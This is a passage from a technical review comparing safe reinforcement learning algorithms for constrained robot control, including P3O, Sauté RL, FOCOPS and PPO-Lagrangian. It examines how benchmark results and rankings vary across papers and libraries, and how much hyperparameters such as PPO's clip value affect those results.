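Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe CUP as significantly better than all the baselines except on Car's goal task. They also report that it earns a reward of 21.27 "within the safety region" on Point's button task, but their table lists a reward of 19.52 and a cost above the limit. It is unclear how many seeds they used, because they report ten in the supplement and three for Safety Gym in the main paper. They trained for 2.5 million steps, a quarter of what Ray and colleagues used for the same robots.

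### P3O: a fixed penalty that switches on at the limit

P3O has no moving multiplier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to minimise

−(PPO's clipped reward objective) + κ · max(0, V),

where κ is a fixed weight and V estimates the new policy's violation:

V = average of max(r·A_C, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_C) + (1 − γ)(J_C − d).

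As before, r is an action's new probability divided by its old one. At the start of an update, r is 1 and the cost advantages average about zero, so V depends only on the last batch and not on earlier violations. If that batch's cost was 10 over the limit and γ is 0.99, V starts at 0.1 and the penalty applies. Training then makes costly actions less likely until V reaches zero or the policy has changed as much as the update allows. If the batch's cost was under the limit, V starts below zero and P3O behaves like ordinary PPO until the estimated cost reaches the limit.

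Unlike the fixed weights that Ray and colleagues rejected, κ applies only to cost above the limit, so it needs to be large enough but not exactly right. Suppose that at a limit of 25, one more unit of cost would let the agent earn 0.5 more reward. This exchange rate is the value of the Lagrange multiplier at the best solution. If κ is 0.3, the agent gains by exceeding the limit. If κ is 2, each unit above the limit adds a penalty of 2 and at most about 0.5 reward, so the agent does best at a cost of exactly 25. A κ of 20 gives the same result, because an agent at the limit incurs no penalty.

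A penalty on the square of the excess lacks this property. For an excess e, the agent would gain 0.5e and lose κe², so it would always choose an excess of 0.25/κ, which is zero only if κ is infinite. Optimisation researchers call P3O's kind of penalty exact because a large enough finite κ removes the excess completely.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions whenever κ is at least as large as the best multiplier. The proof assumes that the best constrained policy also minimises the corresponding Lagrangian, which holds for convex problems but isn't guaranteed for neural networks. They also show that a larger κ magnifies the error from using data collected by the old policy, so a very large value is risky. They rescaled the advantages to a standard size and set κ to 20 in every experiment, though a wide range of values gave similar results.

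The comparison covers two tasks with five seeds and 10 million steps each:

| Task and cost limit | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle, 50 | 253.9 (46.2) | 189.8 (27.7) | 214.5 (57.7) | 232.1 (34.5) |
| Point-Gather, 0.5 | 4.57 (0.51) | 3.49 (0.48) | 3.11 (0.73) | 3.14 (0.51) |

P3O's reward was 34% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on the first task and 31% higher on the second. The paper gives 24% and 23%, apparently because it divides the gap by P3O's reward instead of PPO-Lagrangian's. On Point-Gather, only PPO-Lagrangian's cost is under the limit, so it would win under the strict rule, but P3O's cost is over the limit by just 0.01, a tenth of its margin of error.

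Ant-Circle is the more informative task. PPO-Lagrangian used little more than half of its permitted cost there, and a slowly falling multiplier can cause this kind of overcaution. P3O came much closer to using the full allowance because its penalty vanishes as soon as the estimated cost is within the limit. Of the four methods, P3O offers the most direct evidence that a changing multiplier can be a disadvantage, but this evidence comes from only two tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested P3O with two simultaneous limits and with several agents, but did not compare it with PPO-Lagrangian in those tests.

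### Sauté RL: a budget for every episode

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) changes the problem and leaves the learning algorithm as it is. Each episode starts with a budget z equal to the limit d, and every cost is subtracted from it. The agent sees the remaining budget as part of its state. It receives the normal reward while z is at least zero, and a large fixed penalty at every step once the budget is overspent. In one task, this penalty was 200 times the worst ordinary outcome of a step. These changes are all made in the environment, so any standard algorithm can train on it, and "Sauté PPO" is PPO trained in the altered environment.

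Sauté RL bases its penalty on the cost accumulated in the current episode, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. With a limit of 25, a policy that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 would satisfy PPO-Lagrangian's constraint on average cost, but Sauté RL would penalise every second episode. If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected loss would have to stay within budget with probability one. With a finite penalty, the agent may still exceed the budget on rare occasions if the reward is high enough, so the practical method aims to keep nearly every episode within budget.

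The agent also needs to observe its safety budget. When Sootla and colleagues hid it in a double-pendulum task, the policy became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and did the task much worse. When they removed the penalty, the agent behaved like one with no safety limit. Larger penalties helped up to a point, but values of 10,000 or more produced additional bad episodes, probably for numerical reasons.

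This makes Sauté RL hard to compare with PPO-Lagrangian. A policy that keeps the cost of every episode within 25 also keeps the average within 25, but the reverse isn't true. Sauté RL therefore solves a harder problem, and its best possible reward can't be higher than that of a method that only has to control the average. Where costs are random, it has to keep them some margin below the limit. Sauté RL will tend to look too conservative in a table of average reward and average cost, while PPO-Lagrangian will look unsafe in a plot of single episodes even if it works as intended.

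Sootla and colleagues trained with five seeds and plotted the costs of 100 episodes for each trained policy. PPO-Lagrangian appears only in their simplest test, in which the agent swings up a pendulum with a cost budget of 30. The Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC kept within the budget, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO all had episodes that exceeded it.

Later tests used only TRPO-based methods and CPO, partly because the performance gap between the Sauté and Lagrangian versions was smallest for TRPO. On the double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met the limit on average, but they behaved safely from some starting positions and unsafely from others. On Safety Gym, Sauté TRPO exceeded the budget in only a few episodes, but very poor rewards in a few others lowered its average reward. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO had better average rewards but regularly exceeded the budget.

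The Safety Gym budget skews this last comparison because Sootla and colleagues set it to the average cost of ordinary TRPO, which ignores safety. An agent could therefore meet a limit on average cost without any penalty, so a Lagrangian method had little to correct.

Sootla and colleagues tested a Lagrangian method that limits the average cost of the worst episodes, which makes it a closer match for Sauté RL. This method failed on a robot arm task and was fairly competitive on Safety Gym, although many episodes still went over budget.

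Sauté RL includes the budget in the state, so an agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 can work with any limit in that range, while PPO-Lagrangian normally needs a new training run for each. But Sauté RL does nothing to prevent violations during training, as its inventors acknowledge.

### One baseline, very different scores

Three of the four papers report average results for PPO-Lagrangian on tasks that overlap, so one can check the baseline against itself.

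| Task | Source | Cost limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Zhang and colleagues (FOCOPS) | 24.52 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| Swimmer | Yang and colleagues (CUP) | 24.5 | 35.6 | 54.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle | Zhang and colleagues (FOCOPS) | 50 | 1024.5 | 50.3 |
| Humanoid-Circle | Yang and colleagues (CUP) | 50 | 243.4 | 41.2 |
| Ant-Circle | Zhang and colleagues (FOCOPS) | 50 | 637.4 | 50.4 |
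| Ant-Circle | Zhang and colleagues (P3O) | 50 | 189.8 | 27.7 |

Other methods' scores varied just as much between papers. FOCOPS earned 4529.7 on Humanoid in its own paper but 542.5 in the CUP paper, although Yang and colleagues used the official FOCOPS code. CUP had the highest score on that task in the CUP paper, 1066.8, which is less than a quarter of what FOCOPS had earned two years earlier. Batch sizes differed, and the CUP runs may have been shorter. If so, they measured how quickly each method learns early in training rather than how well it eventually performs.

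The ranking of the methods varies somewhat less between papers than their scores do. FOCOPS earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in most of the shared tasks, whoever ran the test, but the size of its advantage varied much more. On Ant-Circle, it was 52% in the FOCOPS paper and 22% in the P3O paper. On Humanoid, CPO earned more than eight times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian in the FOCOPS paper and almost the same amount in the CUP paper.

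This could happen without bad faith, because inventors know their own method best and quickly notice when it performs poorly, but have less reason to investigate a baseline that does. The multiplier's step size is a likely example of a neglected setting. The FOCOPS and CUP papers each list a single value of 0.01 for PPO-Lagrangian, and the P3O paper lists 0.05. In the FOCOPS experiments, the limits ranged from 20 to 152, so the same percentage violation moved the multiplier more than seven times as fast on one task as on another. FOCOPS worked with the same step size, but a value that suits its policy update may not suit PPO-Lagrangian's.

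## Retests by libraries and independent benchmarks

Conflicting baseline scores are easier to interpret when every method runs in the same codebase, with the same tasks and networks. Two such codebases appeared in 2023: OmniSafe and SafePO, which accompanies the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Later tests were larger and more independent, but their results for PPO-Lagrangian conflict.

### Two shared codebases

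*Safety-Gymnasium* reports SafePO's results on 20 navigation tasks and six tasks with a speed limit. It gives rewards as fractions of unconstrained PPO's and sets the cost limit at 25. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS and CUP earned nearly the same average reward, between 54% and 57% of PPO's. They differed more on the navigation tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on 14 of the 20, CUP on 11, CPO on eight and FOCOPS on seven. On average, CPO earned nearly twice as much reward on these tasks as PPO-Lagrangian but stayed within the limit less often, the same pattern as in Safety Gym, this time with new code.

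*Safety-Gymnasium* also compares SafePO with older implementations of the same methods, and the results sometimes differ greatly. On the Humanoid speed-limit task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of PPO's reward in SafePO but 7% in OpenAI's older code. On the Car button task, the original FOCOPS code earned 53% of PPO's reward with a cost six times the limit, while SafePO's version earned 4% with a cost 1.2 times the limit.

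OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* covers 14 tasks, again with a limit of 25, after 10 million training steps. These four are typical, with the cost in brackets:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS | CUP | P3O | Sauté PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3262 (12.1) | 3099 (14.1) | 3184 (14.8) | 3216 (18.3) | 2637 (20.7) | 2979 (16.8) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6624 (5.9) | 6465 (0.2) | 6489 (13.9) | 6110 (24.7) | 6342 (126.4) | 6401 (17.1) |
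| Point, goal | 13.0 (25.8) | 20.5 (28.8) | 15.0 (33.7) | 14.4 (19.0) | 1.6 (31.1) | 7.1 (20.0) |
| Car, goal | 13.3 (21.7) | 25.5 (43.3) | 15.2 (31.7) | 6.1 (36.1) | −1.1 (50.6) | 7.1 (21.7) |

P3O earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 13 of the 14 tasks and exceeded the cost limit on all eight navigation tasks. Sauté PPO met the limit on 12 tasks, more than any other method in the table, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on eight. These costs are averages, and some vary widely. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Point's goal task has a standard deviation of 35, which is larger than the limit.

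OmniSafe's *Case Study* examines this spread by plotting episode rewards and costs throughout training on four tasks with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached the highest rewards, but their costs varied widely, PPO-Lagrangian's most of all. P3O earned slightly less reward, and its costs varied less. The PID variant, CUP and Sauté PPO also had fewer extreme violations than PPO-Lagrangian. The plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they understate the worst violations.

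Neither library is fully independent of the methods it tests, because Jiaming Ji, first author of both the Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe papers, also co-wrote the CUP paper. Any advantage this gave CUP is hard to see, since CUP had the highest cost of the six methods, 174, on Car's harder button task.

### CRAX: P3O and FOCOPS ahead, PPO-Lagrangian safest

Tomilin and colleagues had less of a stake in the results of their CRAX test, because the only method of their own in it was a simple baseline that subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed weight. CRAX is also fast enough for much longer tests, and each method trained for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as in OmniSafe, with ten seeds.

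In three of the eight tasks, a point robot has to reach goals, push a block, or move in circles inside a boundary. In the others, a robot arm has to reach a target without touching hazards, a two-legged walker must avoid stepping into danger zones, a humanoid must obey a speed limit in one task and crouch under a ceiling in another, and a six-legged "spider" must walk with some of its feet off the ground. Each task has three difficulty levels, which makes 24 comparisons. The winner of each is the algorithm with the highest reward among those that keep their average cost below 25.

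| Method | Wins out of 24 | Share of tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| Sauté PPO | 1 | 25% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |

CRPO has no multiplier and alternates between improving reward and reducing cost. CPO and CUP were not in the test.

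PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most reliably, exceeding it only on the easiest circle task, with a cost of 25.3. But it often earned less reward as a result. On the second level of Point Goal, it earned a reward of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, less than a third of the limit, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

That gap looks suspiciously large, though. FOCOPS earned more than twice as much reward as unconstrained PPO, which got 30.0. Removing a limit can't lower the best possible reward, so PPO must have trained poorly. FOCOPS, P3O and Sauté PPO also earned almost twice as much on the second level as on the first, while the other five methods earned less. Added hazards can't explain this, so the runs may differ in something besides how they handle cost. PPO-Lagrangian's unused cost allowance is better evidence of overcaution than the difference in reward.

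Results on Walker Pathway, the task with the danger zones, support the same diagnosis. Agents trained directly on its hardest level left much of their allowance unused. When Tomilin and colleagues instead started agents from a policy that had learned the task without any limit, they used more of the allowance and earned more reward.

Some of the wins also depend on the strict cost threshold. On the first level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS had a higher reward, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the threshold. If the scoring accepted costs up to 26, PPO-Lagrangian would keep only one win. FOCOPS would win Point Goal but lose two other tasks to CRPO, leaving FOCOPS and CRPO with five wins each. P3O would still have eight.

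Some of P3O's wins also mean little. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, it won with a reward of 0.1, while four other methods scored 0.0. In three of the 24 comparisons, even unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit, so those comparisons test reward learning rather than safety.

### The methods behind the names

CRAX's P3O adapts the penalty weight κ, which the original fixes at 20. κ starts at 0.01, grows by 10% after a violation and otherwise shrinks by 10%, with a maximum of 50. It would take about 80 violations in a row to reach 20. Because κ responds to the measured cost, much as a Lagrange multiplier does, P3O's eight wins are weak evidence on whether a fixed penalty is better than an adaptive one. The low starting value may also explain P3O's large violations during training. The PID variant, by contrast, violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated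 it.

Settings probably explain Sauté PPO's poor record too. It met the limit on 12 of 14 tasks in OmniSafe but on only six of 24 in CRAX, where an agent that had exceeded its budget received a penalty of just −1 per step. On Point Goal, this penalty produced a reward of 34.6 and a cost of 93.6. A penalty of −20 reduced the cost to 12.2 but also reduced the reward to −11.2. Tomilin and colleagues tried three penalties and three discount factors for the budget on each of three tasks, and the method usually either exceeded the limit or failed to learn the task.

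The biggest reversal is on Humanoid Velocity. In the FOCOPS paper, FOCOPS earned nearly ten times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on the Humanoid task. On the first level in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443 and FOCOPS earned 228. In SafePO and OmniSafe, the two earned almost the same reward.

The two tasks have the same name but define cost differently. In the FOCOPS paper, the cost was the robot's speed, so every step added to it. In CRAX, only steps above 1.41 metres per second incur a cost. CRAX also has its own implementations of both methods, and Tomilin and colleagues tuned neither on a humanoid. FOCOPS had a cost of only 3.1 in CRAX, so its penalty should have fallen to zero and is unlikely to explain the low reward. A more plausible cause is that its policy update suits this robot badly, especially as FOCOPS also barely learned to move the walker and the spider.

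### One PPO setting changes the ranking

Tomilin and colleagues took most of their settings from software that other researchers had tuned for robots without safety limits. They then varied these settings one at a time on the easiest levels of three tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps. The clip ε, which limits each PPO update, had the largest effect. The headline results all use 0.3, and the table gives the results at 0.1, with costs in brackets. FOCOPS doesn't use the clip.

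| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.3 | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.1 | P3O, clip 0.1 | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 (23.8) | 37.2 (24.9) | 37.4 (25.3) | 36.8 (24.8) |
| Point Push | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) | 82.1 (25.9) | 50.3 (24.2) |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 (25.6) | 108.7 (24.3) | 116.4 (22.1) | 112.9 (24.3) |

On Point Push, the smaller clip more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward, from half of FOCOPS's to well above it. The PID variant's reward rose to 81.4, so three methods that handle cost differently ended within one point of each other. Most of FOCOPS's lead on this task therefore came from PPO's clip, not the multiplier.

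Tuning also improved FOCOPS. In a separate sweep of 500 million steps, weakening the pull towards the old policy raised its reward on Point Push to 71.2, and updating the multiplier faster raised its reward on Reacher Reach to 131.0. PPO-Lagrangian still leads on Point Push, but FOCOPS leads on Reacher Reach. Nobody has yet compared the two with every setting at its best.

The settings that control safety mattered less. Multiplying PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier step size by ten lowered its reward on Point Push from 32.1 to 23.7, while its cost stayed within 0.3 of the limit. This makes it less likely that poor multiplier tuning explains PPO-Lagrangian's losses, at least in CRAX. More random exploration helped much more. Quadrupling the bonus for trying varied actions raised the reward on Point Push from 25.3 to 70.1.

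Three seeds are few for such conclusions. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest levels and calculated how the 95% margin of error shrinks as seeds are added. On average, it was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still 30% on the hardest. Three seeds can also give similar results by chance. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, two of the tasks in the tuning experiment, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

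Even so, the effect of the clip is probably real. On Point Push it was far larger than the usual differences between repeated runs, it appeared in three methods, and a clip of 0.2 gave intermediate or similarly high rewards. Smaller differences between methods in three-seed studies, including those on Safety Gym, deserve much less confidence.

### Tests in which PPO-Lagrangian was not safe

Three papers that introduce new methods give a less favourable picture of PPO-Lagrangian's safety. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the cost limit to zero, on the grounds that no number of collisions is acceptable where a single one is catastrophic. They used SafePO's default settings, 20 million steps and five seeds on seven tasks. Besides reward and cost, they measured the share of episodes without any violation:

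| Method | Violation-free episodes, average of seven tasks | Reward on Point's harder goal task (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 91% | −1.5 (9.3) |
| P3O | 79% | 0.05 (36) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 71% | 0.11 (17) |
| FOCOPS | 69% | 6.5 (88) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60% | 2.8 (42) |
| CUP | 54% | 7.2 (110) |

PPO-Lagrangian ranks second to last on safety, and CPO, which had far exceeded the limit on Safety Gym, ranks first. But CPO earned negative reward on five of the seven tasks, so its safety was often of no use. The new method, SB-TRPO, gives up some cost reduction in each update so that reward can also improve. It kept 83% of episodes free of violations, with positive rewards throughout.

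When the cost limit is zero, the Lagrangian update can raise the penalty multiplier λ but never lower it, because cost cannot fall below zero. A penalty that has grown too large therefore stays too large. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the result depends heavily on the starting value of λ, since a small one permits unsafe behaviour and a large one makes the agent permanently overcautious.

The multiplier settings can't be the whole explanation for PPO-Lagrangian's violations. With SafePO's settings, each of the 1,000 updates can add about 0.035 to the multiplier λ, so it could approach 35 by the end, when training is almost entirely about reducing cost. The cost on Point's goal task was still 42. TRPO-Lagrangian had the same multiplier settings and a cost of 17, which suggests that the problem was PPO's policy step. Wagner and colleagues point out that a robot in these tasks gets a cost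 only when it touches a hazard and learns little from near misses.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) kept the usual cost limit of 25, so its results are harder to dismiss. Its method compares the costs of recent episodes with a distribution that the designer considers safe, and stops pursuing reward when they look too dangerous. With OmniSafe's default settings, 10 million steps and six seeds, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both stayed above the limit. PPO versions of Sauté RL exceeded it by less, but still often. In the last fifth of training on the two goal tasks, CPO kept 26% of episodes within the limit, compared with about 99% for SteinGate.

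However, Chemingui and colleagues did not tune most of the methods they compared against beyond the default settings, which makes for a weak test of a baseline. OmniSafe's figures for PPO-Lagrangian on those goal tasks, 25.8 and 21.7, are much closer to the limit. The share of episodes within the limit is also a demanding measure for methods that control only the average.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) extends P3O with a method called C3PO, which lets each update use only a fraction of the gap between the current cost and the limit. If the cost is 15, the limit 25 and the fraction 0.1, an update may raise the estimated cost by about 1. P3O is the special case in which the fraction is 1. The smaller fraction is meant to keep the agent from reaching the limit too early, which can leave it stuck with a safe but poor policy. Milosevic and colleagues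 report that C3PO performed better and controlled cost more tightly than existing methods of this type, in a comparison that included PPO-Lagrangian, its PID variant, P3O and CPO.

### Limits, training length or settings

Changing only the limit can change how methods rank. Wagner and colleagues repeated some runs with a limit of 15, but none with PPO-Lagrangian. On Car's circle task, counting only reward from violation-free episodes, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 11 to CPO's 0.96 at a limit of zero, but 6.8 to CPO's 8.3 at a limit of 15. CPO's share of violation-free episodes fell from 99% to 54% at the higher limit. The zero limit therefore accounts for much of CPO's apparent safety, and probably for some of PPO-Lagrangian's trouble. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian adapted reliably to limits of 15, 25 and 35.

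But the limit can't explain why PPO-Lagrangian stayed above 25 in the SteinGate experiments and below it almost everywhere in CRAX. Training length may explain the difference, since the SteinGate experiments used 10 million steps and CRAX used 500 million. But PPO-Lagrangian came close to the limit on Safety Gym's simpler robots after 10 million steps, so short training doesn't by itself prevent compliance. On Point Push in CRAX, FOCOPS stayed first and P3O second when training was extended from 300 to 500 million steps.

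Batch size may matter more than the total number of training steps. CRAX's listed settings use about 262,000 steps for each round of updates, compared with roughly 16,000 in the SteinGate experiments on the goal tasks. A larger batch gives a steadier estimate of the average cost, which keeps the Lagrange multiplier steadier. No study has varied batch size while holding everything else fixed, so this remains a guess.

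For reward, the evidence points more clearly to settings, because changing only the clip value reversed a ranking. However, that experiment covered only three of the 24 comparisons, all at the easiest level. Tomilin and colleagues ran their whole evaluation in two weeks on a single graphics processor, so repeating it with a clip of 0.1 would be practical and would show how many of P3O's and FOCOPS's 14 wins would remain.
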